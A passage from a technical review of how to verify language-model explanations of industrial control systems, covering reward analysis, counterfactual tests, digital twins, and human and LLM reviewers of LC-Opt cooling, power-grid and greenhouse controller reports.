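Many plants also have a cause-and-effect table, which lists the action that the control system should take for each fault. *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz, 2026) generates such a table and explains it in plain language. A fixed query collects the table's rows from a knowledge graph of a small plant that mixes and bottles liquids. Each row lists a piece of equipment, a fault, its symptom and cause, the required action and the operating mode. GPT-4o-mini then turns each row into a short narrative for operators and a formal rule that software can check. The prompt tells the model not to invent thresholds, equipment or sensor tags.

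The test produced 15 rows covering eight faults, such as a partly open inlet valve that makes a tank fill more slowly. All the formal rules had valid syntax and referred only to items in the graph, and a program found no conflicts between them. These checks could still miss a rule that closed the wrong valve, because it would have valid syntax and refer to a real item, and it might not conflict with any other rule. Comparing each rule directly with its row would catch this mistake. Vyas and colleagues report that the narratives were accurate and contained no invented equipment, but they judged this only qualitatively.

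If a report states that the controller closed a valve because a pump had failed, a program can look up whether such a table prescribes that action for that fault. But the table is a specification, and the code in the plant may differ from it. A symptom can also have several causes. A slowly filling tank might have a partly open valve, a clogged pipe or a weak pump, so a report that correctly restates one row of the table could still misdiagnose the fault.

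### What the reward can rule out

The rewards for LC-Opt's two learned policies at each step are

cabinet reward = −Σ T

tower reward = −Σ P

where T is the temperature of each blade group and P is the power used by each tower cell. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Environment Implementation*, a page of the project's documentation, gives the same formulas. The two policies act in the same simulated plant and affect each other through it, but each was trained on its own reward.

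The cabinet reward contains no term for energy. Cooling three blade groups by 2 °C each would raise the reward by 6 however much power the pumps and towers used, while saving 10 kilowatts at the towers without changing the blade temperatures would leave it unchanged. Yet the published report on the warm cabinet says a coolant setpoint of 40.95 °C was chosen "for energy conservation". The action may save energy, but nothing in the reward supports the claim that the policy chose it for that reason.

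Several other motives fail the same test:

| Stated purpose | Controller | Does the reward support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Save energy | Cabinet | No. It has no term for power. |
| Avoid excessive cooling | Cabinet | No. Colder blades always earn more. |
| Keep blades below 40 °C | Cabinet | Only indirectly. Cooling a blade from 26 to 25 °C earns as much as cooling one from 41 to 40 °C. |
| Lower blade temperatures | Cabinet | Yes |
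| Reduce tower power | Tower | Yes |
| Protect the blades | Tower | No. It has no term for blade temperature. |

The second row also applies to published reports. One describes a coolant setpoint as sufficient "without excessive cooling", and the report on the warm cabinet credits the controller with "sidestepping unnecessary cooling".

The answers would be different for another controller. Zhan and colleagues' reward for the air-cooled data centre in China penalises fan speed, valve opening and temperatures above their limits, so a report on that controller could reasonably give both saving energy and staying within limits as objectives. The language model's prompt should therefore include the reward and an instruction to describe any other benefit as an effect.

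A "yes" in the table doesn't confirm a motive, because training may not have taught the policy to earn the reward in every situation. For example, coolant at the 40.95 °C setpoint would heat the coolest blade group, which lowers the reward. Replacing "to save energy" with "to cool the blades" would make the report agree with the reward, but the explanation would still make no sense. It would be more useful to report that the action appears to conflict with the controller's objective.

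LC-Opt's exact reward is also uncertain. Blade temperatures in the tests were well above zero, so the cabinet formula can only give negative numbers, yet Naug and colleagues report positive rewards of about 1,700 per cabinet. The code may add a constant at every step, which wouldn't change which action is best. But Hewlett Packard Enterprise's page lists a target temperature among the variables used for the reward, although neither formula contains one. If the code uses a target, "to keep the blades below the target" might be a legitimate motive after all. As with trim and respond, the checker should use the code that ran during training.

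### Limits and interlocks around a learned policy

A learned controller in a real plant would normally run inside a layer of written rules, including output limits and interlocks, which block or force an action under certain conditions. Naug and colleagues plan to develop such "guardrails" in simulation before any live test, to stop the controller from breaking temperature or power limits.

This layer can be the reason for an action. Suppose a policy requests a coolant setpoint of 31.5 °C and a guardrail limits it to 30 °C. A language model given only the final value might write that the controller chose 30 °C to balance cooling against energy use. A program can show that this is false by applying the limit to the request, which gives 30 °C and confirms that the guardrail determined the final value. If an interlock had switched on a backup pump instead, an engineer could trace that signal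 backward in the same way as a turbine trip. Explaining why the policy requested 31.5 °C would still require rerunning the policy.

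## How can counterfactual tests show whether a stated cause is real?

A causal claim implies that something would have been different without the cause. A counterfactual test makes that one change, holds the rest fixed and compares the results. For a controller there are two questions to test:

- Would the policy have acted differently if an input had been different? A program runs the policy on the actual observation x and on an altered observation x′, then compares the actions π(x) and π(x′).
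- Would the plant have fared worse under another action? A program simulates both actions in a digital twin, with the same weather and computing load, then compares temperatures and power use.

"The controller sent more coolant to branch 2 because its heat load was high" gives a reason for the controller's action, while "The extra coolant kept branch 2 from overheating" describes the action's effect. Either can be true without the other, and a fluent report may combine them in one sentence.

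The first test needs only a copy of the policy and runs almost instantly on a network as small as LC-Opt's. The second test needs a simulator that is accurate even for actions the plant never took.

### An invented policy that follows heat load

Suppose a cabinet policy gives each branch a share of the coolant equal to its share of the heat:

vᵢ = Lᵢ / (L₁ + L₂ + L₃)

The policy also receives the blade temperatures but ignores them. The heat loads L are 20, 45 and 35 kW, and the blades are at 34, 39 and 36 °C, so branch 2 gets 0.45 of the coolant. A language model that sees only these numbers writes that branch 2 received the most coolant "because branch 2 is hot". Branch 2 does have the hottest blades, so the log fits this explanation. A program then reruns the policy with one input changed at a time:

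| Change | Coolant shares, branches 1 to 3 | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.45, 0.35 | |
| Branch 2's blades at 33 °C instead of 39 °C | 0.20, 0.45, 0.35 | Its temperature made no difference |
| Branch 2's load at 30 kW instead of 45 kW | 0.24, 0.35, 0.41 | Its heat load mattered |
| Branch 1's load at 40 kW instead of 20 kW | 0.33, 0.38, 0.29 | Branch 1's load mattered too |

The stated cause fails the counterfactual test. A correct report would cite branch 2's high heat load, and it could add that branch 1's low load left more coolant for the other branches.

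Testing one altered value isn't enough to rule out a cause in general. A learned policy might ignore temperature below 40 °C and react strongly above it, so the program should try several values across the normal range. It should also turn off any randomness. LC-Opt's policies output a probability distribution during training, and two draws from it could differ even with the same inputs.

A program can also search for the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the decision. *STACHE* (2025) pairs this "minimal counterfactual" with a region around the current inputs in which the action stays the same. In the invented example, branch 2 stops getting the most coolant if its load drops by more than 10 kW, to below 35 kW, and no change in temperature has that effect. An operator could use the 10 kW margin to judge how robust the decision was.

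This method suits LC-Opt's tower controller, which chooses among a few setpoint steps. The cabinet controller's outputs are continuous, so almost any change in an input would move them slightly. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as a different action, such as a change of more than 0.05 in a branch's share. Finding the smallest input change also requires putting kilowatts and degrees on a common scale, perhaps by dividing each by its normal variation.

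Testing the plant can give a different result from testing the policy. If the total flow is 20 kg/s and the coolant behaves like water, the coolant warms by 1.2 °C in every branch under the policy's split, but would warm by 0.7, 1.6 and 1.3 °C under an equal split. The extra coolant therefore lowered the temperature rise in branch 2 by about 0.4 °C. If the blades would also have been about 0.4 °C warmer without it, they would have reached 39.4 °C, still below a 40 °C limit. The explanation "because its heat load was high" would then be true, but "to prevent overheating" would claim an effect the action didn't have. Flow also changes how well heat passes from the blades to the coolant, so a real test would need the twin.

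### How a test on the inputs can go wrong

Like SHAP's mixtures of typical and actual values, altered observations may be physically impossible. A tester can reduce this risk by keeping the changes small or by searching the log for real moments with the same heat loads but a different temperature.

Correlated sensors can hide a cause. Suppose two sensors measure the temperature of the same blades and always agreed during training, so the network learned to rely on only one. If the program changes only the other sensor's reading, the action stays the same, and the tester may wrongly conclude that blade temperature doesn't matter. Changing both readings together avoids this mistake.

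LC-Opt's rule-based baseline has memory, so its setpoint can stay low for hours after an episode of overheating, and altering the current temperatures won't show why. To test whether the overheating is the cause, the program has to restore the controller's state from before the episode and replay the log without the overheating. LC-Opt's learned cabinet policy takes only current temperatures and loads, so the program can test it with a single observation.

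A decision can also have more causes than it needs. Take the baseline at a setpoint of 20.0 °C with five cabinets above their critical temperature. Each generates three requests, and each request lowers the setpoint by 0.3 °C, but the setpoint can't go below 18 °C:

| Cabinets above critical | Calculation | New setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 − 4.5 = 15.5 | 18.0 °C |
| 4 | 20.0 − 3.6 = 16.4 | 18.0 °C |
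| 3 | 20.0 − 2.7 = 17.3 | 18.0 °C |
| 2 | 20.0 − 1.8 = 18.2 | 18.2 °C |

Removing the requests from any one of the five cabinets doesn't change the setpoint, so testing one cabinet at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters. The setpoint changes only when three cabinets cool down. A program should therefore test groups of inputs whenever no single input seems to matter.

### A test on a simulated power grid

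Counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have been applied in a few simulations of engineering systems, including a power grid and the water tanks that Kim and colleagues used. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) omits these and states that the methods have so far been applied only in simplified environments such as Gridworld and Atari games.

In *XRL-LLM*, Jadhav, Sevak and Bui (2026) trained a controller to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value on a standard test grid with 33 connection points, called buses. The controller observes the 33 voltages and the state of four devices. At each step it can switch one of two capacitor banks, move one of two transformer taps, or do nothing. Over 50 test episodes, it cut the number of buses outside the voltage limits by 90.5%.

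For each action, a version of SHAP ranks the inputs, and GPT-4o-mini turns the top three into an explanation. The prompt also contains the voltages, the action, the grid layout, and what each device does. In 30 scenarios, the explanations scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.09 for template sentences and 2.46 for the SHAP numbers alone. GPT-4o-mini assigned all of these scores, including those for its own explanations.

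The counterfactual test is more informative. The program changes the electrical load at a bus that SHAP ranked highly, to bring its voltage closer to nominal. It then recalculates the whole grid and runs the controller on the result. The attribution passes if the controller chooses a different action. The program doesn't set the voltage directly because the voltages of connected buses depend on one another, and changing one alone would create an impossible grid.

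Overall, 66% of the tests on the top three inputs passed. The pass rate was 81% under critical loading and 52% under light loading. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a few badly affected buses dominate the decision when the grid is under stress, while no single bus dominates under light loading. A report that names a main cause is therefore least reliable under light loading, when operators may have little reason to question it.

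The 81% figure is uncertain. It probably rests on fewer than ten scenarios, because the 30 scenarios cover four load levels, and a separate comparison in the same paper gives 74% for critical loading. In that comparison, a cruder gradient-based attribution method still passed 50% of the time. Some passes may happen only because the controller changes its action easily. Running the test on randomly chosen buses would show how many, but the paper doesn't report such a result.

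One drawback of recalculating the grid is that reducing the load at one bus also raises the voltage at its neighbours. A pass therefore proves that a different load at that bus would have led to a different action, but not that the controller was responding to the named voltage. The effect of the load is probably what an operator wants to know, but an engineer looking for a faulty sensor would have to change the named voltage reading alone and accept a physically impossible grid state.

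The test also covers only the attributions, not the sentences that GPT-4o-mini writes from them. One sample explanation in the paper gives heavy loading of the branch "downstream" as the cause of low voltage at bus 17, and recommends the capacitor at bus 24 for local support. In the standard layout of this grid, bus 17 is at the end of the main line and bus 24 is at the end of a separate branch, so nothing is downstream of bus 17 and the support wouldn't be local. The attribution could pass its test even if the advice sent the operator to the wrong device. Simulating the grid with that capacitor on and off would show how much it helps bus 17.

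### Turning an explanation into rules

Terra and colleagues test the text of their explanations. A program turns each condition in the text, such as "interference is low AND signal strength is high", into a rule for choosing an action. It weights the rule by how often the controller took that action when the condition held, then chooses the action with the highest total weight. If an observation fits no condition, the program uses the nearest one. It can then compare the rules' choices with the controller's on recorded data, or run the rules in place of the controller in the simulator.

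The most industrial of the team's four test cases is a simulated mobile network in which a controller tilts antennas up or down by one degree or leaves them alone:

| | Agreement with the controller | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller | – | 0.554 |
| Rules with six levels per input | 80.2% | 0.505 |
| Rules with two levels per input | 70.4% | 0.544 |

The coarser rules matched the controller less often but earned more reward. An explanation can be a good guide to running the network and a worse guide to what the controller does, so agreement and reward need separate scores. With six levels, the rules matched the controller 80.2% of the time overall but 72.9% when each action counted equally, so they must have been weaker on the rarer actions. In two other test cases, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the rules failed at the task, which Terra and colleagues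 attribute to wrong actions at a few critical moments.

Agreement on recorded data can't separate causes that always occur together. Suppose the policy in the invented cabinet sends the most coolant to the branch with the highest load, and that branch also has the hottest blades at every moment in the log. The rule "the hottest branch gets the most coolant" would then agree with the policy 100% of the time. The rule would start to fail if the program scored it on altered observations, with the temperatures of two branches swapped and the loads unchanged. Converting explanations into rules makes this test easy, because a program can run a rule on any observation but can't run a paragraph of text.

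### Checking a pattern over many steps

Reports also contain general claims, such as "the controller sends coolant where the heat is", which a long log can confirm but a single action can't. Naug and colleagues measured how closely valve opening follows heat load for two versions of LC-Opt's cabinet policy. The multi-head network has one set of outputs for the valves and another for the coolant setpoint and flow, while the single-head network produces all of these from one set.

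| Policy | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 0.680 | 0.136 |
| Single-head | 0.215 | 0.051 |

The claim is a fair summary of the multi-head policy but a poor one of the single-head policy, and a language model with general knowledge of cooling might well write it about both. The ordinary correlations are low even for the multi-head policy, which Naug and colleagues attribute to a nonlinear relationship.

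Part of the reason may be that valve openings are shares of the coolant. If all three heat loads in the invented cabinet doubled, the shares would stay at 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35, even though that policy follows the heat perfectly. A fairer test would compare each branch's share of the coolant with its share of the heat rather than with its load in kilowatts.

A correlation still doesn't show whether the policy responds to heat load or to something that rises with it. A program can check this by repeating the input test across the log. For example, it could lower one branch's load by 5 kW in each of 1,000 logged observations and count how often that branch's share falls. A count of 950 would support the general claim. The other 50 observations would be worth listing for an engineer, since the general claim would be wrong about them.

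### Would the plant have fared worse?

One can test an action's effect by running a simulator twice from the plant's logged state, once with the actual action and once with an alternative. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found six works that explain a controller by comparing two such runs. Most compare the rewards, and some compare how often each action occurs or what kinds of risk arise. Kim and colleagues' "what if" queries work similarly.

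The result of a counterfactual test depends on how long the simulation holds the alternative action before the original policy resumes control. In one of the six works, the simulation applies the action the user proposed and then returns control to the original policy. If a cooling controller resumes after one step, it may correct the change at once, and the original action will seem unimportant. If the simulation holds the alternative for an hour, the difference will be larger, but a real controller might never have kept to that action for so long. A report should give the duration along with the result.

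Errors in the twin are harder to deal with, because the plant's log records only what happened under the action taken. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) separates what can be checked against data from what can't. Engineers can compare the twin's prediction for the actual action with the log, but to trust its prediction for the alternative, they must also assume that the twin is about as accurate there. That assumption is more plausible for two similar setpoints than for an action unlike anything in the data.

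Even a good fit can leave a wide margin. Suppose that, for both actions, the twin's probability of a blade being below any given temperature is within 5 percentage points of the true one, and that blades are always between 20 and 50 °C. By Laudy's formula, the twin's estimate of the average difference between the actions could be wrong by up to

2 × 0.05 × (50 − 20) = 3 °C

This is a worst case, because some errors cancel in a comparison. A twin that runs 1 °C too warm in both simulations still gives the correct difference between them. But a twin can also match the log closely and mispredict the effect of a change.

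For example, the digital twin of Frontier's cooling system in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* matched a year of data from the building's water loop with an error below 2.7%. During that year, however, the pumps ran at fixed settings of about 200 kg/s in winter and 350 to 400 kg/s in summer. The data therefore contain little direct evidence about a summer day at 200 kg/s, the kind of alternative needed to report energy savings.

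The result of a counterfactual test on a digital twin depends on the twin's equations. This twin assumes that pump power rises with the cube of the flow, so halving the flow would cut power to 12.5% of its original level. If the true exponent were 2, power would fall only to 25%. The study therefore tries exponents from 2 to 3, and a report that quotes a saving could likewise give a range.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) proves that records of normal operation, however many there are, can't certify a twin's causal accuracy without strong assumptions, such as that nothing unrecorded influenced both the actions and the results. If operators raise the coolant flow whenever they expect a heavy computing job but don't log that expectation, high flow will tend to come before hot blades. A twin fitted to those records might then predict that more coolant heats the blades. The paper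 proposes searching for cases in which the twin is demonstrably wrong. Engineers can then stop using it for claims about those conditions, though finding no such cases wouldn't prove the twin accurate.

Simulating an alternative can also test a language model's advice. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo situations in which a simulated cleaning robot was about to fail. The model explained each mistake and proposed another action, and a model checker then recalculated the exact risk. With the new actions, the robot's probability of running out of energy fell from 0.603 to 0.406. Always taking the policy's second choice instead raised it to 0.660.

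Gross and Spieker reviewed 44 explanations and found only about three quarters of them correct, so some were wrong even though overall risk was lower. A similar check on LC-Opt's published advice would have shown whether running the tower harder reduces overcooling before an operator tried it.

### When the controller's own problem is readable

The two questions coincide for a model predictive controller. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the hours ahead, searches for the lowest-cost series of actions within the limits, applies the first action and repeats the process. It chooses actions because of their predicted consequences, and a program can read the costs and limits it used.

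Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, use this to explain such controllers in a simulated greenhouse, a building and a chemical plant. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the limit that mattered most. The optimiser returns a multiplier for each hard limit, which measures how much the cost would fall if the limit were slightly looser. If the multiplier on a minimum temperature is 0.30 per degree, allowing 0.1 °C less would save about 0.03. A limit that isn't restricting the solution has a multiplier of zero.
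2. Solve the problem again without that limit. If the action changes and the predicted temperature now breaks the limit, the limit was a cause of the action.
3. Add the physical background. A causal graph records relationships such as "more sunshine raises the temperature", and a statistical method looks for delayed patterns in past data, such as heating that follows two hours after a drop in outdoor temperature.
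4. Pass the evidence to GPT-4o, which writes the explanation and has no part in deciding the cause.

The program checks possible reasons in a fixed order, from safety limits to historical patterns, and selects the first one with enough support as the main reason. Cost savings come fourth, so an action that both keeps the plant within a safety limit and saves money gets a safety explanation.

In one example, the controller sets the heating to 70% at 07:45, when the greenhouse is at 21.9 °C. A method that uses only current readings would struggle to explain this, since the greenhouse is already warm. The reason is in the predicted temperatures for 10:30, which are 20.2 °C with the heating and 17.5 °C without it.

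The written explanation then misstates what 17.5 °C means. It describes 18 °C as the hard safety limit, but in the paper's own list the safety limit is 14 °C and 18 °C is the bottom of the comfort range. Without heating, the greenhouse would have been half a degree too cool for comfort but still 3.5 °C above the safety limit. Naagarajan and colleagues maintain that their method's failures are errors of emphasis and never factual mistakes, but this looks like a factual mistake. The error matters to an operator deciding whether to turn the heating down.

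Naagarajan and colleagues compared the method with LIME, which fits a simple formula to a controller's behaviour near the current inputs, and with MPC-XAI, a baseline of their own that is based on sensitivity analysis. Answer correctness measures how closely an explanation matches a reference written by people, in both wording and facts:

| | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
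| Correctness, Hierarchical Causal Abduction | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| The same after calibration | – | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Correctness, LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| Faithfulness, Hierarchical Causal Abduction | 0.312 | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| Faithfulness, LIME | 0.086 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| Faithfulness, MPC-XAI | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The greenhouse's score of 0.478 is clearly better than LIME's 0.311, though it doesn't mean that 47.8% of the explanations were right. Calibration, which adjusts how large a multiplier must be in each plant before the program treats a limit as active, raised correctness to about 0.88 in the building and the chemical plant. The greenhouse enforces its comfort ranges through penalties in the cost function, which have no multipliers, so the 0.88 can't be read as an improvement on its 0.478. Experts who saw the explanations rated their accuracy only 3.29 out of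 5.

Faithfulness has an unusual meaning here: the share of statements in an explanation that the current readings or the multipliers support. The near-zero scores are therefore less damning than they look. A sentence about tomorrow's cold weather lowers the score even if the forecast caused the action. A template that copies out the readings gets a perfect score. Naagarajan and colleagues therefore present the low scores as a trade-off for explaining predictions.

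That doesn't fully explain the low scores. LIME uses only current inputs, so it should score well on this measure, yet it scores even lower in the greenhouse and the chemical plant, and barely above zero in the building. The metric may have missed statements that the data did support. These scores are weak evidence for or against the method, and they don't measure whether an explanation names the real cause.

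GPT-4o's writing can also affect which cause an explanation puts first. In 67 greenhouse scenarios, a template with no language model put a correct cause first 71% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o and 84% for Claude Sonnet 4, with all three given the same evidence in each scenario. The language models mostly helped in this test, but a plant that wants the program to decide the main cause would have to check that the text names the cause the program chose.

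In the greenhouse, the method's most common error was to present a preventive action, the kind it was designed to explain, as a response to current conditions. It did this in up to 45% of cases. Redundant limits are also a problem, because removing one changes nothing while the other still applies, as with the five hot cabinets. If the controller's model of the plant is wrong, re-solving the problem still shows why the controller acted but may not show what would have happened.

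These tests don't transfer directly to a controller like LC-Opt's. Hierarchical Causal Abduction needs an optimisation problem that a program can read and solve again, and Naagarajan and colleagues leave model-free reinforcement learning, in which the controller has no model of the plant, to future work. LC-Opt's cabinet policy computes its action in one pass through a network, with no forecast to inspect or limit to remove. Engineers could change the reward and train a new policy, but its actions might differ for unrelated reasons, such as the random start of training. They can still test a written guardrail around the policy by removing it and rerunning the step, but to test the policy itself they have to change its inputs.

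## What does expert review catch, and when should operators act on a report?

Programs can check a report's numbers and, with a copy of the controller, many of its stated causes. They are worse at judging whether advice is sensible or whether a report omits something important, so developers often ask human experts to judge these things. In LC-Opt's published reviews, the expert found fault with one explanation and approved the other ten, though several of those ten contradict the numbers printed beside them.

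### LC-Opt's expert verdicts

Naug and colleagues asked people with knowledge of the field to judge explanations on three criteria:

- Faithfulness: does the explanation agree with the observation and the action?
- Completeness: does it account for every relevant part of the action?
- Correctness: is it factually right and consistent with theory?

The first criterion is weaker than its name suggests, because an explanation can be consistent with both and still name a cause that did not affect the policy's action.

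Hewlett Packard Enterprise publishes eleven explanations with an expert's verdict on each. The first two concern the warm and cool cabinets from LC-Opt's main text. The expert criticized only the first, which didn't fully explain the controller's other settings or why it divided the coolant as it did.

The other nine explanations come from numbered steps, probably of a single simulated run, and give all temperatures, heat loads and settings on a scale without units. According to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's description of the simulator, pump speed and coolant setpoint each run from −1 to 1. The explanations call the pump value a differential pressure. Six of them interpret it, and the expert approved all six:

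| Step | Coolant setpoint | Pump value | Language model's interpretation of the pump value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.625 | −2.185 | Highly aggressive cooling, using significant power |
| 2 | −0.600 | −1.197 | Proactive cooling |
| 9 | −1.211 | −1.043 | Gentle circulation, using minimal power |
| 7 | −0.079 | −0.823 | Low pump energy |
| 13 | −1.377 | 1.765 | Unusually high pressure |
| 22 | −0.729 | 1.869 | Extreme pressure, highly aggressive cooling |

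These interpretations can't all be right. If a negative value means strong pumping, the model was wrong at steps 7, 9, 13 and 22. If it means weak pumping, the model was wrong at steps 2 and 5. Either way, the expert approved at least two errors.

The documentation doesn't say which direction on the scale means more pumping, but presumably a higher number for speed or pressure does. If so, step 5 had the weakest pumping and the warmest coolant setpoint of all nine steps, so its cooling was the gentlest, but the model described it as highly aggressive. The model then recommended raising the pressure to a positive value to save energy, which would speed up the pump. The expert called the recommendation to reduce cooling "absolutely correct".

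Half of the 18 pump and setpoint values in these examples lie outside the range of −1 to 1, but this appears in neither the explanations nor the verdicts. One possible cause is the random noise that training adds to each action so that the policy tries new settings. In LC-Opt this noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.6, enough to push some values well past the limits. If the noise was still on, part of each action was random, and temperatures or heat loads could not explain that part.

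### Praise for the odd split, criticism of the sensible one

The expert also approved two doubtful judgements about how the controller divided the coolant. The table assumes that the heat loads use the documentation's example range of 0 to 400 kW:

| | Step 9 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat load, branches 1 to 3 | 28, 0 and 28 kW | 0, 56 and 0 kW |
| Share of coolant | 0.07, 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.09, 0.74 and 0.17 |
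| Language model's judgement | Appropriate | "Highly illogical" |
| Expert's verdict | "A sensible strategy" | The model found "a significant flaw" |

At step 9, branch 2 was idle but got almost half of the coolant, while branch 1 got about a seventh as much as branch 3 for the same heat. At step 25, branch 2 was the only branch producing heat and got most of the coolant, close to the ideal that Naug and colleagues describe. The language model's objection was that branch 2 was already one of the coldest, but its printed temperature was slightly higher than the other two. Even if the true range of heat loads is different, branch 2 had the lowest load at step 9 and the highest at step 25.

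The explanation for step 13 is wrong in a different way. The language model found no local reason for the high pump pressure, so it suggested that the controller was responding to "a global system parameter not visible in this local state". The expert called this insightful and plausible. But the cabinet policy receives only the three temperatures and three heat loads, so no other parameter can have directly influenced its choice. "Reason unknown" would have been a better answer, and anyone with a list of the policy's inputs could have rejected the guess.

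Some of the approved advice is impossible to follow. At step 16, the model recommended a coolant setpoint above 1.0, the top of the scale. At step 25, it recommended minimising the three valve openings, but they must add up to 1.

In other cases the model's explanation left out a risk. The explanation for step 1 correctly gave the hottest branch's share of the coolant as 96.3%, but omitted that branch 1, which had the highest heat load, received only 2.8%. The expert approved this explanation too, although completeness was one of the criteria.

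Expert review can miss errors that anyone could find by comparing a few numbers. The scaled values probably made the errors harder to spot, since few engineers know offhand what a pump speed of −1.043 means. The reviewer also read the values alongside a fluent explanation, which may have made the errors easier to overlook.

The eleven verdicts are weak evidence about expert review in general. Hewlett Packard Enterprise selected the examples "to showcase" the language model's abilities and reports one verdict for each, with no blinding, independent second rating or planted errors. Several verdicts praise the approach as well as judging the explanation, for example by calling it a perfect use case. The nine scaled examples cover only light heat loads, in the bottom 14% of the scale, so they don't show how well the expert would review reports on a heavily loaded cabinet.

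In their conference slides, Naug and colleagues describe this work as validation by domain experts and reduce the criteria to two, "trust" and "comprehensiveness". They define trust as whether the explanation matches the action. An operator needs more than this match before trusting a report, because an explanation can match the action and still recommend the wrong response to it.

### When several experts disagree

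Using more than one reviewer shows where their judgments differ. Naagarajan and colleagues collected 155 ratings of explanations from Hierarchical Causal Abduction, their method for explaining predictive controllers. The seven raters were four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists. They saw each explanation alongside plots of the controller's predictions and limits.

| | Average rating out of 5 | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
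|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.43 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 3.29 | 0.12 |
| Trust | 3.21 | 0.14 |
| Usefulness | 3.08 | – |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. The score of 0.12 for accuracy means the raters disagreed 88% as much as they would have by chance.

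Naagarajan and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the raters' different priorities, such as mathematical rigour or practical advice. That is a reasonable explanation for disagreement about usefulness, but whether a safety limit is 14 or 18 °C does not depend on the reader's job. The psychologists among the raters were probably better at judging clarity than control engineering.

The raters agreed more when comparing methods. In 62 to 71% of comparisons, they preferred Hierarchical Causal Abduction to LIME or SHAP for identifying the root cause, explaining the timing of an action or supporting a decision. This preference supports using it over those two methods, but its explanations can still be wrong.

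For a plant, averaging the ratings would be a mistake. If six raters give an explanation 4 out of 5 and the seventh gives it 1 because the temperature limit is wrong, the average is still 3.6. The wrong limit matters more than the average, so any specific factual objection should trigger a check of the data.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review far more reports than a person can. Belouadah and colleagues tested language models as reviewers on 198 explanations of a simulated spacecraft's actions, which people had already graded from 0 to 2 for soundness and fidelity. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 graded the same explanations, and the researchers used the majority grade, or the highest if all three disagreed. Using the highest grade favours approval, so a plant would do better to use the lowest.

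The team measured agreement with the human grades by weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Here O is how often the human gave grade i and the models gave grade j, and E is how often that would happen by chance. The weight w grows with the square of the difference between the two grades, so confusing a 0 with a 2 counts four times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2. The paper's abstract gives a kappa of 0.77, but its results table gives 0.627 for soundness and 0.611 for fidelity.

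The models gave exactly the same soundness grade as the human in 76.3% of cases. The human gave 148 of the 198 explanations a 2, so a program that gave every explanation a 2 would have matched almost as many of the grades (74.7%).

Of the 38 explanations that people had graded unsound, the models caught about 25 and rated 7 fully sound. They identified only one of the 12 borderline cases. Belouadah and colleagues then added typical mistakes to correct explanations, bringing the number of unsound ones to 95. The models caught 76 of these (80%) and rated 9 sound.

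The planted errors were probably easier for the models to spot than the natural ones, so a test that used only planted errors would have overstated the models' ability. If the verdicts on the original 38 explanations stayed the same, the models caught 51 of the 57 planted errors, or 89%. Belouadah and colleagues take the improvement from 66 to 80% as a sign that the models are fairly reliable when the test set is more balanced, but adding unsound explanations does not by itself make each one easier to recognise.

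The team found two patterns in the reviewing models' mistakes on borderline cases. The models sometimes rejected a correct explanation because its wording differed from the prompt's, for example "assists" instead of "increases" rightward movement. This mistake mostly disappeared when the reviewing model came from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. The reviewing models also gave full marks to fluent explanations that made a few correct statements but were otherwise vague.

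The second pattern is more worrying in a plant, where a report may have ten correct numbers and one false cause. Splitting the report into single claims before review would help, because the correct numbers could not then raise the false cause's grade. Today's models are much stronger than the three in this test and would probably catch more errors. A plant can test this on its own reports.

### A more demanding review

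A review is more informative if it measures how many errors the reviewers catch. A plant could do this as follows:

1. Draw reports at random from the log, then add extra reports on unusual actions. The developers should not choose the examples.
2. Plant one error in about half of the reports. Copy the kinds of error that occur naturally, such as a reversed sign, a wrong branch or a cause that the controller can't observe.
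3. Show each reviewer the raw data first, with names and units. Ask what the controller did, whether it looks right and what the reviewer would do.
4. Then show the report and ask for specific errors and omissions as well as a grade.
5. Use at least two reviewers who didn't build the system, and don't let them confer or know which reports contain planted errors.
6. Publish the detection rate for each kind of error, the false alarms, and the natural errors that the reviewers or later checks found.

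The third step would probably have helped in LC-Opt's review. An expert who had first written down which branch was warmest at step 25 would have been less likely to accept that branch 2 was one of the coldest.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share a reviewer misses. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of similar ones (95% confidence limit). Catching all of 60 lowers that limit to 5%. Results for one kind of error don't apply to another, so catching 60 wrong units is little evidence that a reviewer would catch false causes.

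Even good reviewers let some errors through. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and the reviewers catch 80% of these but also reject 10% of the correct reports. They would reject 40 wrong reports and 95 correct ones. Of the 865 that pass, 10 would be wrong. Review would cut the error rate from 5% to about 1.2%, but about 70% of the rejected reports would be correct. A plant needs a quick way to recheck rejected reports, or people will start to ignore the rejections.

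Reviewers can't confirm a stated cause by reading a report, though at step 1 the expert wrote that the controller was "clearly reacting" to the high temperature in branch 3. Experts' time is better spent on questions such as whether the advice is practical, whether the report omits a danger, and whether the controller's action makes sense.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

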